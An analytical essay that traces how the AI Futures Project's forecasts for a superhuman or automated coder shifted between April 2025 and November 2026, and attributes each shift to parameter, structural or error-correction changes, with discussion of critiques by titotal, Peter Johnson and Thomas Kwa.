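Better growth data moved the older models' dates earlier, but the AI Futures Project moved its own date later, mostly by rewriting its equations. The model it published with AI 2027 in April 2025 forecast a superhuman coder (SC) in January 2027, and the model that replaced it in December 2025 forecast the same milestone in December 2031. The project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) lists the causes of the delay and estimates how many years each one added, which few forecasters have done for their own revisions.

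This comparison is cleaner than most because both dates are for SC, use Eli Lifland's estimates, and each come from a single run with every parameter set to its median. The new model's headline milestone is the slightly easier automated coder (AC), but it also gives a date for SC. The delay can therefore come only from the equations, the numbers in them and any mistakes in the code.

### Sixteen doublings in 21 months

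AI 2027 came with two timeline models. The project's comparison used the simpler one, which extrapolates METR's time horizon, although Lifland had given more weight to the other.

Lifland and Jurkovic started from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which could do 15-minute tasks with 80% reliability, and guessed what time horizon an SC would need. Lifland thought six months would be enough on a company's real work. But real work is messier than METR's tasks, and the people METR timed were not the very best engineers, so he raised the figure to 10 years on METR's scale, with an 80% interval from one month to 1,200 years. Jurkovic's estimate was six weeks. At 2,000 working hours a year, going from 15 minutes to 10 years is an 80,000-fold increase, or slightly more than 16 doublings.

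The first doubling took 4.5 months. Lifland gave a 45% chance to exponential growth, in which every doubling takes 4.5 months, and 45% to superexponential growth, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. He gave the other 10% to growth in which doublings get slower. Sixteen doublings take about 73 months with exponential growth and about 37 with superexponential. In both cases, the AI needs roughly four more months to become cheap and fast enough to count as an SC.

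Those are months at the 2024 pace of progress, and the model assumed that AI would speed progress up. In the model, half of AI progress came from software and half from compute. Lifland estimated that AI already made software research about 1.1 times as fast and that an SC would make it 8.5 times as fast, and the code interpolated between the two. Compute kept its old pace, so when software research ran at three times its normal speed, overall progress ran at twice its normal speed.

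The formula in the April code shortens the wait from 41 months to about 21 in the superexponential run, and from 77 months to about 40 in the exponential run. Companies' internal models are about a month ahead of their public ones, which makes both dates a month earlier. Counting from April 2025 gives the end of 2026 and the middle of 2028, close to the published dates of January 2027 and September 2028. In both runs, research help from less capable AIs nearly halves the wait for one that can do all of a company's coding. Most later revisions weakened that help.

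### What the December model does differently

The December model still extrapolates METR's time horizon, but ties it to effective compute instead of calendar time. In the median case, each doubling of the horizon takes 8% fewer orders of magnitude of effective compute than the last. Effective compute depends on a company's training compute and its software efficiency. Forecasters enter the growth in training compute for each year, and the model calculates the growth in software efficiency from the research that goes into it.

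Software research has two inputs, labour and the computing power used to run experiments. People supply all the labour at first, and AI supplies more as it automates more coding. The AI Futures Model calculates the speed-up from the share of coding that AI can automate. The April model instead interpolated between an estimate of today's speed-up and a guess at the speed-up when the SC arrives. Software also gets harder to improve as it advances, as in Davidson's research equation.

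A separate part of the model covers research taste, meaning skill at choosing research directions and learning from experiments. It matters mostly after AI has automated all coding, so it affects the forecast of what follows SC more than the SC date. The simulation starts in 2012, which lets the authors compare its early years with what happened. They had not done this before publishing the April model.

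### Where the five years went

| Change | Delay to SC | Kind of change |
|---|---|---|
| New estimates, mostly for the growth of time horizons | About 1 year, including 0.6 from new measurements | Parameter |
| Diminishing returns to software research | Part of about 2 years | Structural |
| A less optimistic account of how much AI helps before SC | Part of the same 2 years | Structural |
| Fixing a bug in the old formula for that help | Part of the same 2 years | Error correction |
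| Slower projected growth of compute and staff | About 1 year | Parameter |
| Computing power for experiments as an input to research | About 1 year | Structural |

Parameter changes account for about two of the five years. The other three come from new equations and a corrected mistake. AI Futures Project traces only 0.6 years of the delay to new observations and says better modelling changed its views more than new evidence did.

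Even the new observations are open to interpretation. The 0.6 years reflect 80% time horizons that grew more slowly than Lifland's April estimates implied. The calculation excludes 50% time horizons, which were doing better, notably for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. The growth rate also depends on the starting date. GPT-5 reached an 80% horizon of 26 minutes in August 2025, up from 15 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. That is a doubling time of about seven months counted from Sonnet's release in February, or about four months counted from the publication of the April model, whose simulations started at Sonnet's 15 minutes.

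By December the authors had raised their median doubling time from 4.5 months to between 5.5 and 6. They also now assumed that each doubling would take 8% less time than the last, rather than 10%. Putting both new values into the April arithmetic, with 5.75 months for the doubling time, delays SC by about nine months, which is most of the one-year delay in the first row of the table.

The slower growth of compute and staff is a different sort of parameter change, a revised guess about how much a leading company will spend and hire over the next several years. Its effect depends on the rest of the model. When Lifland updated the same two projections in May 2025, the median of the time-horizon model didn't change, probably because a slowdown near the end of the decade can't delay a coder that arrives in 2027. The slowdown can add a year only after other changes have pushed the date into the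 2030s, so applying the revisions in another order would have given this row a smaller number.

The December model adds experiment compute as an input to software progress. In the April model, labour was the only input, so a company with many more AI coders would improve its software correspondingly faster. In the December model, as in Davidson's, the extra coders also need chips to test their ideas.

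The project does not divide the two years in the middle of the table among their three causes. It attributes half of the difference between the two models' speed-ups to the bug and half to the choice of curve. In separate tests reported in its other publications, diminishing returns added 13 months to the median of the simulations and fixing the bug added nine. If the choice of curve added as much as fixing the bug, the three would total 31 months, which is more than the two years in the table.

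Part of the mismatch comes from mixing two kinds of median. More than half of the simulations have no superexponential growth, so their waits are longer and the bug shortens them by more. In the superexponential run with median parameters, the intended formula turns the 41 months of progress into about 27 months of waiting instead of 21, so the bug shortens the wait by only about five or six months. Allowing a similar amount for the choice of curve leaves a little over a year for diminishing returns. This rough reconstruction suggests that diminishing returns were the largest of the three factors.

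### What a doubling of research is worth

Davidson's research equation illustrates the argument for diminishing returns. In it, software grows faster with more research input (exponent λ) and more slowly as the software improves (exponent β). If λ and β both equal 1, research input has to grow 3x a year to keep software improving 3x a year, because each improvement is harder to find than the last.

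If AI doubles research input from today onward, to twice what it would otherwise have been, software improves twice as fast at first. But each improvement is harder to find as software gets better, so the extra growth fades. After t years, software is 2 × 3^t − 1 times as good as today, compared with 3^t without the doubling. The April model left out this effect, so in that model a permanent doubling of research input doubled the growth rate permanently.

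| Years after the doubling | Software with no doubling | With diminishing returns | Lead | With the growth rate doubled for good | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3x | 5x | 0.46 years | 9x | 1 year |
| 2 | 9x | 17x | 0.58 years | 81x | 2 years |
| 3 | 27x | 53x | 0.61 years | 729x | 3 years |
| Long run | | Twice as good as without the doubling | 0.63 years | | No limit |

With diminishing returns, the doubling saves about 0.6 years in all, because software that is twice as good is 0.63 years ahead when it improves 3x a year. After three years, almost all of that gain has occurred, and software is growing only 2% faster than it would have without the doubling. With Davidson's values, λ = 1 and β = 0.8, the total gain is about 0.8 years.

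The same reasoning applies to larger speed-ups. If AI multiplied research input by 8.5, the figure Lifland expected from an SC, and never improved again, the total gain would be just under two years. In practice AI would keep improving and the multiplier would keep rising, adding further gains. Each increase would still save only a limited number of months, whereas in the April model an increase saved more time with every year that passed.

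The authors wrote that they had not realised the April model made this assumption, so the change could also be classed as a corrected mistake. I class it as structural because it required a different equation, whereas fixing the interpolation bug only made the code do what the authors had already intended. Under either label, the change was not a response to news about AI. Davidson's model had included diminishing returns two years before AI 2027, and their absence from the April model could have been noticed without any AI system released in 2025.

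### Five years or three and a quarter

The five-year figure depends on which of the April model's dates one starts from. If the time horizon grows exponentially, the April model reaches SC in September 2028, so the delay to December 2031 is only 3.25 years.

AI Futures Project prefers the five-year comparison because growth is also superexponential in the new model's median run. That seems right for an accounting exercise, since both sides then assume the same trend shape. Starting from the exponential run combines a switch to superexponential growth, which would have brought the April date forward by 20 months, with other revisions that pushed it back by five years. A reader who never believed in superexponential growth could still reasonably say that the model's date slipped by 3.25 years, because the April forecast gave the exponential and superexponential variants equal weight.

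The same switch to exponential growth makes a larger difference in the December model. Daniel Kokotajlo reported that it delayed AC by five years, to 2034, with his other parameters unchanged. With a doubling time of about four months, close to the recent pace, his exponential run reached AC in 2030. The shape of the trend matters more in this model because the feedback from AI research is weaker than in the April model, where it greatly shortened every wait.

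The median across all simulations also moved by about five years, from August 2027 in the April model to around mid-2032. The new model still gives a 9% chance that SC arrives before the old median.

Lifland's own forecast moved less than his model's, from 2030 for SC in April 2025 to the middle of 2032 for AC in December. His April date was later than his models' because he suspected they had undiscovered faults and expected most of these to make the dates too early, so it already allowed for much of the later correction. His December adjustment again allowed for unknown faults, and for possible shortages of training data.

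Kokotajlo relied more on the equations. He wrote in December that his intuition was still something like the AI 2027 story taking a year or two longer, and that AC did not feel more than five years away. But he thought his intuition was probably wrong and mostly followed the model, so changes to its equations changed his beliefs almost directly.

### What the critics found in 2025

Two outsiders found many of the April model's faults within weeks. Peter Johnson's comments prompted an update that Lifland dated 7 May 2025. The update moved the time-horizon model's median from August 2027 to February 2029. Lifland and Jurkovic published the effect of each change.

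| Change in May 2025 | Effect on the median SC date | Kind of change |
|---|---|---|
| Diminishing returns to software research | 13 months later | Structural |
| Superexponential growth becomes more likely as horizons lengthen | 5 months later | Structural |
| Uncertainty about software's share of progress | 3 months later | Parameter |
| Software's share raised from 50% to 55% | 1 month earlier | Parameter |
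| Uncertainty about how fast the doublings shorten | 1 month later | Parameter |
| New projections for staff and compute | None | Parameter |

The effects add up to 21 months, but the median moved by 18. Lifland explained that each figure came from 5,000 simulations and could be off by a month or two. The most likely year for SC moved only from 2026 to 2027. In the other model, which adds up the gaps between a benchmark and real work, the median moved from December 2028 to March 2030.

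The longer critique came in June from titotal, a pseudonymous blogger and computational physicist, who had written most of it before the May update appeared. titotal's main target was the superexponential curve. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, infinitely many doublings take only 4.5 ÷ 0.1 = 45 months. Starting from a horizon of 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes adds 36 doublings but lengthens the wait for a 10-year horizon only from about 37 months to just under 45, even without counting any speed-up of research by AI. titotal did not think a curve so insensitive to its starting point was a sound basis for a forecast.

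titotal also ran the model backwards. For 2022 the April code gave a total pace of AI progress about 0.6 times that of 2024, which meant that progress had become 66% faster by early 2025 because of AI. Jurkovic had estimated that AI made algorithmic progress 3% to 30% faster. Some of the speed-ups for earlier years were below 1, as if AI had been slowing research down.

Another objection was that the data did little to constrain the forecast. titotal fitted two curves, each with three free parameters, to METR's 11 data points. Both matched the past closely, but one reached an infinite horizon by 2030 and the other reached a horizon of a few months. The simulation in the second AI 2027 model used dates the forecasters had entered themselves. It never used the fitted curve of scores on METR's RE-Bench tasks that the model seemed to be based on. A graph that the project had circulated as the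 AI 2027 trajectory came from neither model.

Lifland and Kokotajlo replied within days and at first thought the critique would not move their median much. Lifland later said it plausibly would. The AI Futures Project's full reply, *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, appeared in December. The project disagreed with most of the criticisms but paid titotal and Johnson $500 each for finding mistakes.

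The backward run had exposed the interpolation bug. The corrections that titotal and Johnson prompted, plus a few small ones of the authors' own, moved the April model's median from August 2027 to November 2029 and lowered the probability of SC by the end of 2027 from about 55% to about 30%. Repairs to the old model therefore account for about 27 months of the roughly five-year shift in the simulation median.

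The corrected model reproduced past time horizons much better with superexponential growth. The authors put this down partly to luck, since they hadn't tested the model against past data before publishing. They removed the RE-Bench stage from the new model. They also found another bug in the circulated graph that made the curve rise too fast during 2025. The curve was higher than the model's actual forecast, so when they compared new AI systems with it, they understated the evidence for their forecast.

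The authors defended superexponential growth and said they should have given it a probability above 45%, for two reasons. First, METR measures horizons in human working time, so an AI that beats people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon, which an exponential trend never reaches. Second, very long tasks depend mostly on general skills, such as planning and catching mistakes, that carry over from one long task to another. Doubling the horizon from 1,000 years to 2,000 should therefore take less additional ability than doubling it from one minute to two.

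They replied to the nanosecond example that a forecaster who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling time, because doubling time depends on the level of ability, not the date. On this view, if an AI starts at a horizon of one millisecond and reaches a five-month doubling time at 15 minutes, its first doubling would have taken about 40 months.

This answers titotal's example, but the shape of the curve between today's horizon and the SC's still rests on judgement. The argument from infinite horizons implies that the trend must bend at some point if an AI with an infinite horizon is ever built, but it could stay close to exponential until shortly before then. Lifland rated how hard different doublings seemed before he checked what the ratings implied. Each doubling came out about 7% easier than the last between hours and weeks, and about 30% easier between weeks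 and years. By his reckoning, the model's constant 8% is therefore somewhat too steep at short horizons and much too gentle at long ones. He found no better function that was equally simple.

The two sides also disagree about what a model like this is for. titotal wants strong theory or a tested fit to data before anyone bases decisions on a forecast, and recommends plans that hold up under extreme uncertainty. Lifland replied that people can't avoid betting on a timeline, since even someone deciding whether to spend three years at law school assumes something about when AI will arrive. He thinks an explicit model with known faults is better than an unexamined guess. This is a fair defence of making models but a weaker defence of any particular date, because repairs could move the forecast by 27 months without any new information about AI.

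### Eight parameters instead of 33

In February 2026 Thomas Kwa of METR reduced the December model from 33 parameters to eight. In *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, he objected in particular to how much the larger model depends on time horizons. He wrote that changing how quickly the doublings get easier could move the larger model's AC date from 2028 to 2049, and he considered the time horizon too poorly defined to pin that rate down.

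His version leaves out time horizons, superexponential growth and research taste. It follows one main quantity, the share f of AI research tasks that AI can do:

software growth rate = (people ÷ (1 − f))^α × (compute)^ζ × (software level)^−β

As in Davidson's model, people concentrate on the tasks that AI can't do, so at 99% automation each person's effort is multiplied a hundredfold. But the exponent α is only about 0.2 at the middle of Kwa's assumed ranges, so a hundredfold increase in effective labour raises software growth only about 2.6 times, and β gradually removes that gain. The share f rises along an S-shaped curve as effective compute grows and never reaches 100%.

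Kwa's median date for 99% automation is 2032, given as the middle of the year in one place and late in the year in another. Much of this date follows from the waiting-time formula alone. Kwa assumed that AI could do between 25% and 50% of research tasks in January 2026. Going from the midpoint of that range to 99% takes about 6.3 orders of magnitude of effective compute, using the middle of his range for how quickly automation spreads. Software was improving 5x a year and compute was growing 2.6x, which together make 1.1 orders of magnitude a year, so the wait is about 5.7 years and ends in the autumn of 2031. Feedback from AI shortens the wait, and the slower growth of compute and staff that Kwa assumes from about 2029 lengthens it by roughly the same amount.

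Kwa's result is close to the December model's date for SC, but the two dates are for different events. His milestone includes deciding what to research, which SC does not, and doesn't require the AI to work 30 times as fast as the best engineer. His inputs also aren't independent of other models, since he took the parameter ranges from other timelines models and from asking colleagues, and his compute projection after 2030 approximates the one in the December model. The agreement is evidence that a date in the early 2030s doesn't depend on superexponential horizon growth or a detailed treatment of coding, but it isn't evidence that the shared assumptions about growth are right.

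The simple model fits the April forecast less well. Even at the fast end of Kwa's ranges, with AI doing half of research tasks at the start, the same division gives 99% automation in autumn 2028. Feedback would bring that date forward, but not as far as January 2027.

Slow automation alone can move the median into 2036 if effective compute has to grow more than about 37-fold to take AI from automating half of research tasks to 73%. Kwa's range for that growth runs up to about 67-fold. Strongly diminishing returns, with β at 0.9, give about 2034, and he judged that getting past 2036 would take both. He concluded that any reasonable model will put superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress hits a wall or people deliberately slow it down. That is too strong a conclusion from a model he spent about 15 hours on and whose parameters he called educated guesses. He would have liked to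 test it on earlier years, but AI automated so little research before 2025 that the data show almost none of the effect he was modelling.

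## The AI Futures updates of April and August 2026

Kwa objected to the equations in the December 2025 model, but the AI Futures Project did not change them in its next revision. On 2 April 2026 the authors changed a few numbers, and their medians for the automated coder (AC) moved about a year and a half earlier. On 16 August they changed the model's structure substantially, and the medians hardly moved. In November they moved their dates again and put a harder milestone in the headline.

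### April: faster numbers in the same equations

Daniel Kokotajlo's median for AC moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Their medians for top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) also moved about 1.5 years earlier. AI Futures Project attributed these shifts partly to changes in the model's inputs and partly to factors outside the model.

| Reason given in April | What changed | Kind of change |
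|---|---|---|
| METR's new version of its time-horizon measurements, 1.1 | The data behind the trend | Parameter |
| Results for Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 | The data behind the trend | Parameter |
| Faster growth of time horizons | Present doubling time, from 5.5 months to 4 (Kokotajlo) or 4.5 (Lifland) | Parameter |
| Claude Opus 4.6 impressed Kokotajlo | His 80% time horizon required for AC, from 3 years to 1 | Parameter, but borderline |
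| The passage of time | Estimate of the current coding uplift | Parameter, minor |
| Kokotajlo's view of progress after AC | A few numbers that make it slightly faster | Parameter, minor |
| Rapid growth in the use of coding agents and in Anthropic's revenue | Nothing in the model | Judgement |
| Events running at about 65% of the pace in AI 2027, which would put AC in 2028 | Nothing in the model | Judgement |
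| Some company researchers still expecting automated AI research soon | Nothing in the model | Judgement, with little weight |

The authors shortened the doubling time because version 1.1 showed a faster trend than version 1.0, the new models stayed on the fast trend that began in 2024, and the authors had analysed the existing data further. The new measurements, the new models and the faster doubling time are therefore not separate causes. The further analysis is not news about AI, and the authors could have done much of it in December.

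The authors argued that some AI company researchers' expectation of AC by 2029 is slight evidence for it, since there would be good reason to doubt it if none of them expected it. They also noted that many other researchers expect AC later.

The project did not estimate how many months each change contributed, but a rough calculation can separate Kokotajlo's two largest. Suppose the best AI had an 80% time horizon of one hour in April 2026, about where the trend from GPT-5's 26 minutes in August 2025 would have put it. Suppose also that each doubling takes 8% less time than the one before, as in the December model's median run. At 2,000 working hours a year, a one-year horizon is about 11 doublings away and a three-year horizon about 12.6. The wait for n doublings is then

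wait = first doubling time × (1 − 0.92^n) ÷ 0.08

With Kokotajlo's old values, the wait is about 45 months and ends in December 2029. With his new ones, it is 30 months and ends in October 2028. Those dates are close to the ones he published, though partly by luck, since the calculation leaves out research feedback and the later slowdown in compute growth that the model projects. The faster doubling accounts for 11 or 12 of the 15 months saved, and the lower requirement for about three. The lower requirement saves little because it removes only the last doublings, which take about 40% as long as the first. If doublings did not get shorter, the same cut would save six to nine months.

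Lifland's median moved at least as far as Kokotajlo's, although he changed the doubling time by less and did not lower the requirement. His date was further away, so a proportional speed-up removed more months. Cutting the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4.5 shortens any wait by 18%, which is about 13 months of the 70 or so between April 2026 and early 2032. The remaining half year of the shift probably comes from the new models raising the starting point, and from more of the progress happening before the assumed slowdown in compute and hiring.

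### A requirement of one year instead of three

Kokotajlo's cut is a parameter change because AC is still defined as the same event, and the one-year horizon is only his estimate of what AC requires.

There is a practical case for calling it a milestone change. A reader of the April update asked how anyone would know that AC had arrived, since there might be no point at which the company's preference became clear. Without a visible event, outsiders may use the time horizon instead. An AI with an 80% horizon of 18 months would then count as AC under Kokotajlo's April forecast but not under his previous one. The requirement also refers to METR's scale, and METR had just revised its measurements, so the years in "one year" and "three years" may not be quite the same unit.

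How to classify the cut depends on the evidence for it. If Opus 4.6 did more useful work than its measured horizon would suggest, that is evidence that a company could manage with a shorter horizon, and the event is unchanged. If it was impressive because its horizon was longer than expected, the faster trend already captures that, and lowering the requirement as well counts the same surprise twice. The update mentions only the model's "impressiveness", which could mean either. AI Futures Project agreed with a reader who inferred that the forecasts were fairly sensitive to how impressive new models seem and only slightly sensitive to what company researchers predict.

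If doublings keep getting shorter, the cut changes the date by only about three months, so the classification makes little difference. It matters more if growth is steadily exponential.

### The medians that April started from

According to the April update, its changes happened after the December model was published. Kokotajlo's earlier median of late 2029 is consistent with this, because his December test of exponential growth delayed AC by five years, to 2034.

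Lifland's published AC median in December was the middle of 2032, but the April update gives his previous figure as early 2032, which was his median in January. A note added to the web page of *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) links to forecasts by Kokotajlo and Lifland dated 26 January 2026, so the April comparison probably starts from the January set. The update does not explain the difference of a few months. Lifland's median moved by about two years measured from December, or a little over a year and a half measured from January.

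### August: three ways to place the automated coder

The December model calculated the effective compute required for an AC from the time horizon a forecaster thought an AC would need. In April, a reader asked the authors what else might change their minds. They said a solid trend in coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers' work, would be much better evidence. They thought revenue might also be useful evidence, for instance if income from AI coding seemed about to overtake the combined income of all software engineers.

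By August both were in the model. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) named two "huge weaknesses" of the time-horizon method. The first is that nobody knows which horizon corresponds to AC, or whether any finite horizon does. The second is that people disagree strongly about how superexponential the trend is, which can change the date enormously.

The revenue method assumes that the annualised revenue of the leading AI developer grows exponentially with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The forecaster guesses how much revenue the leading developer will have when AC arrives. Revenue had so far risen tenfold for every 15 ECI points, which at 15 points a year would mean tenfold annual growth, but the authors expected a slowdown and used a median of five to seven times a year. They had already doubted a straight-line extrapolation of revenue in April, when it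 implied that Anthropic would end 2026 with $100 billion of annualised revenue and OpenAI with $60 billion. Anthropic had less compute than OpenAI, so overtaking it by that much would require far higher margins or giving up computation needed for research. The method does not model profit margins or how much computation a company devotes to serving customers, though both affect revenue.

The uplift method works differently because the model already predicted uplift. One part of it combines human engineers and AI agents into a total amount of coding labour, and three settings control that part:

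- how much AI speeds up coding today;
- how task difficulty is spread out, which determines whether automation comes gradually or nearly all at once;
- the level of ability at which AI alone can do the whole range of coding tasks.

Under the uplift method, the forecaster enters how fast uplift is growing now, and the model calculates the level of ability for full automation that is consistent with that growth. Under the other two methods, the forecaster sets that level from a time horizon or a revenue figure.

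Each author runs the model with all three methods and combines the results using personal weights, and all of them give uplift the most weight. They think the uplift that corresponds to AC is easier to estimate than the corresponding revenue or time horizon, and that uplift's growth with effective compute is closer to exponential than that of time horizons. Time horizons are easier to measure than uplift, and revenue is a less direct sign of coding ability than either.

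The uplift method's advantage is that its target is less uncertain. A tenfold error in the target shifts the forecast by a similar amount under each method, roughly 13 to 17 months at the authors' rates if growth is exponential. But Lifland's 2025 range for the horizon that a superhuman coder would need ran from one month to 1,200 years, a more than 10,000-fold difference. By contrast, Kokotajlo's two figures for the uplift at AC are 20x and 32x.

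### The uplift arithmetic

AI Futures Project also published a simple version with only three inputs. It tracks uplift minus one, because an uplift of 1x means that AI gives no help, and the excess over 1 is what AI adds. If that excess doubles at a steady rate, then

months to AC = doubling time × log₂[(uplift at AC − 1) ÷ (uplift now − 1)]

Kokotajlo put the present uplift at 2x, the uplift at AC at 20x, and the doubling time of the excess over 1x at five months. The excess has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.25 doublings, or 21 months. The table changes one input at a time and counts from mid-August 2026.

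| Uplift now | Doubling time of the excess | Uplift at AC | Wait | Arrival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | 5 months | 20x | 21 months | May 2028 |
| 2x | 3.5 months | 20x | 15 months | November 2027 |
| 2x | 5 months | 32x | 25 months | September 2028 |
| 4x | 5 months | 20x | 13 months | September 2027 |
| 1.2x | 5 months | 20x | 33 months | May 2029 |
| 1.04x | 5 months | 20x | 44 months | April 2030 |

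The 32x target comes from the full model's median run. Kokotajlo used 20x because the full model doesn't account for the fact that companies can get AI to do coding tasks in ways less efficient than a person's. Using 32x instead of 20x adds less than four months because the formula uses the logarithm of the target.

Present uplift matters a good deal more. METR's study found an uplift of 1.04x to 1.2x, which METR thought was too low because developers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. In April 2026 Anthropic's employees reported a geometric mean of 4x. Ryan Greenblatt privately estimated 1.7x for all the labour in AI research, which suggests a higher figure for coding alone. Kokotajlo treated 1.04x as something like a lower bound. Using 1.04x instead of 4x makes AC arrive two and a half years later. The uplift method therefore replaces a very uncertain target with a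 very uncertain starting point, which is still an improvement because researchers can measure today's uplift but not the time horizon of an AI that nobody has built.

The doubling time is based on Anthropic's surveys. Reported uplift rose from 1.25x with Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4x with Claude Mythos Preview about seven months later, so the excess over 1x grew twelvefold, doubling roughly every two months. Mythos Preview was well above Anthropic's long-run trend on the capabilities index, so the authors corrected for that and got a doubling time of about 3.5 months. The two surveys are not strictly comparable, because the earlier figure is a median among 30 heavy users of Claude Code. Kokotajlo chose five months partly because Lifland and Greenblatt both had the impression that the doubling was slower.

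Anthropic's staff may overestimate how much AI helps them. A constant exaggeration would make the estimate of present uplift too high, but it would not make the doubling time look too short. If everyone reports 0.2 too much, for example, the true figures are 1.05x and 3.8x, and the excess over 1x grew even faster than the surveys suggest. The doubling time would look too short only if the exaggeration grew with each new model.

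A reader raised the more basic objection that uplift measures what engineers achieve with AI, while AC is about what AI achieves without them. If AI did 95% of the coding work instantly and people still had to do the rest, uplift would be 20x. But a company that dismissed its engineers would finish nothing, so it would not yet have an AC.

The full model avoids this problem by defining AC directly as the point at which a company would rather have only AI than only people, which is where the 32x comes from. It then has to assume that AI will become able to do the last tasks. The share of coding tasks that AI can do follows an S-shaped curve whose ceiling is above 100%, whereas the curve in Kwa's simpler model never reaches 100%. The authors think it unrealistic that some important coding tasks would always remain easier for people. Their view is plausible in the long run, but the method would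 still give too early a date if a few tasks remained easier for people for several years.

### How much the agreement is worth

All three methods gave similar dates for AC. Kokotajlo found this striking because he had guessed the inputs without working out what they implied, and it made him slightly more confident in his forecast.

Kokotajlo also used a method outside the model, comparing actual progress with the AI 2027 scenario. AI 2027 put AC at about the beginning of 2027, and its authors now estimated that reality was moving at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace. At 75%, the 21 months from publication to AC become 28, and AC arrives in mid-2027. At 60%, it would arrive in early 2028, which Kokotajlo thought was close to the results of the other three methods. He moved his median one month earlier because of this comparison. The estimated pace had been 65% in April, and the rise is partly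 due to a change in grading, since the authors had dropped some older predictions and begun to estimate public and internal uplift separately.

The agreement is weaker evidence than three independent forecasts would be. Each method estimates the effective compute that AC requires, and the model converts that estimate into a date using the same projections of compute and staff, so an error in those projections would move all three dates together. Halstead noted that the authors had not updated the projections since December, and said he now expected companies to spend more. The authors also conceded that they might have chosen inputs that confirmed their existing views, although they tried not to look at the results first. Lifland had seen the simple uplift model's results before he set his own uplift inputs.

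### What changed beneath the August medians

Several August changes pushed in opposite directions.

| August change | Likely effect on dates | Kind of change |
|---|---|---|
| Uplift and revenue as ways of placing AC | Small, because the methods agree | Structural |
| Simulating the training run of the leading AI model | Slower progress after AC | Structural |
| Higher estimates of how fast AI's research judgement improves | Faster progress after AC | Parameter |
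| No longer assuming that research today runs at a human-only pace | Later AC | Error correction or structural |
| Dates conditional on the fastest technically feasible progress | Earlier, for any author who had allowed for slowdowns | Milestone |

Until August, a better algorithm helped the simulated AI as soon as researchers found it. In reality, a company has to train a model with the new algorithm before that model can do better research. The training-run step adds this delay to the feedback loop, which makes very fast progress after AC less likely. It also lets the authors estimate what would happen if governments restricted the computation available for AI development, which they needed for their policy proposals.

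Lifland partly offset it by raising his estimates of how quickly AI's research taste improves and of how much more the best researchers' taste is worth than a median researcher's (from 3.7x to 4x). Both changes came from unpublished tests by P-Zero Research, a new organisation that evaluates research taste.

Lifland again set his dates later than the model's output to allow for unknown mistakes, but by less than he had for AI 2027, because he thought the new model was much better tested. Halstead published his own forecast for the first time. The model gave him a 70% chance of AC by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. He thought this was overconfident and lowered the figures to 60% and 80%. He worried that the bottleneck might be whether people can trust an AI's reasoning and intentions, which may improve more slowly than its technical skill.

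For the period after AC, Halstead added rules to the simulations instead of shifting the final date. In a quarter of the simulations, for example, TED-AI could not arrive within six months of AC, because real research may include sequential steps that the model leaves out. These rules are a judgemental adjustment, but they resemble new equations. A later version of the model might well include them, and the same belief would then count as a structural change.

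### As fast as technically feasible

The August condition, that AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible, also defined what the project was forecasting. The authors thought a date forecast under this condition was more informative than one that depends on guessing how likely various slowdowns are.

The August forecast uses the same name, AC, and the same description of the AI, but it is for when AC would arrive if nobody held development back, rather than when it will actually arrive. A forecast of actual arrival can be checked by waiting, but if governments impose a long pause in 2027, no one will ever observe the date in the August forecast.

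Halstead's figures illustrate how far apart the two dates may be. He gives 60% by January 2030, so his median for technically feasible progress is before 2030. If he also gave a 25% chance to a slowdown that would keep AC away until after 2035, his probability that AC actually arrives would be three quarters of his figures for technical feasibility, or 45% by January 2030 and 60% by January 2035. Interpolating in a straight line puts the median in the autumn of 2031, with no change in his view of the technology.

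The clarification brings the date forward only for authors who had allowed for slowdowns, and it does so without any new evidence. The update doesn't identify which authors had, so a small part of August's slight shortening may come from the clarification. The condition also matters because AI Futures Project wants a slowdown. Earlier in August it had published proposals for pacing AI development in the United States. If governments adopted them, AC would arrive later but the forecast would stay the same.

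### November: a harder milestone and an earlier date

The project published one more timelines update by mid-November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), which forecast that a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) would probably arrive in 2027. Roughly, a company would rather have an SAR and no human researchers than the world's best human researchers and no AI. The main reason for the update was METR's report on Anthropic, which attributed perhaps 80% of the company's acceleration to AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues took this to mean that AI had multiplied the overall pace of progress by 1.7.

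This was unlikely under their August model. Even in Kokotajlo's version, the most aggressive, AI had less than a 4% chance of speeding up progress by at least 1.7x in November.

The authors kept the model's equations and parameter ranges but discarded every simulation that didn't match the 1.7x estimate. This is a parameter change, since the remaining runs are those whose parameters fit the new observation. The median date for SAR in those runs was February 2027. When the authors also required the runs to show a 1.2x acceleration in May 2026, the median moved later, because a higher figure in May means slower growth between May and November.

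A forecast based on less than 4% of the simulations is fragile. Those runs probably combine several parameter values that produce fast progress and that the authors had thought unlikely. If the model missed the acceleration for some other reason, those values could be wrong. The authors looked for the reason but reached no strong conclusions.

They also used several simple extrapolations, which are structural alternatives to the model:

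- AI's research taste, growing in a straight line at the recent rate, gives July or September 2027.
- The share of work at each level of automation, which Anthropic had published for its own research, gives late 2027.
- The rate at which each point on the capabilities index adds more uplift gives July or December 2027.
- Uplift reported by employees, growing exponentially, gives mid-2028.

The method most like the one they preferred in August gives the latest date. Davidson's toy model predicts superintelligence in around a year if better software alone can sustain the acceleration, which would also put SAR in 2027.

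Comparing Kokotajlo's April AC median of mid-2028 with an SAR date in 2027 understates how much the authors changed their minds. AC has to do a company's coding, while SAR has to do its research as well, so the headline date moved earlier even though the milestone became harder. In August, Kokotajlo had given SAR a 50% chance of arriving before 2029, and the other authors had later dates. For TED-AI, which the project had forecast all along, the authors' November probabilities of arrival before 2028 ranged from 35% to 65%, so their medians fell on both sides of that date.

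The wording of the condition on the dates also changed, to "no substantial deliberate slowdown". This is a little weaker than assuming the fastest technically feasible progress, because ordinary commercial reasons could still make development slower than the technology allows.

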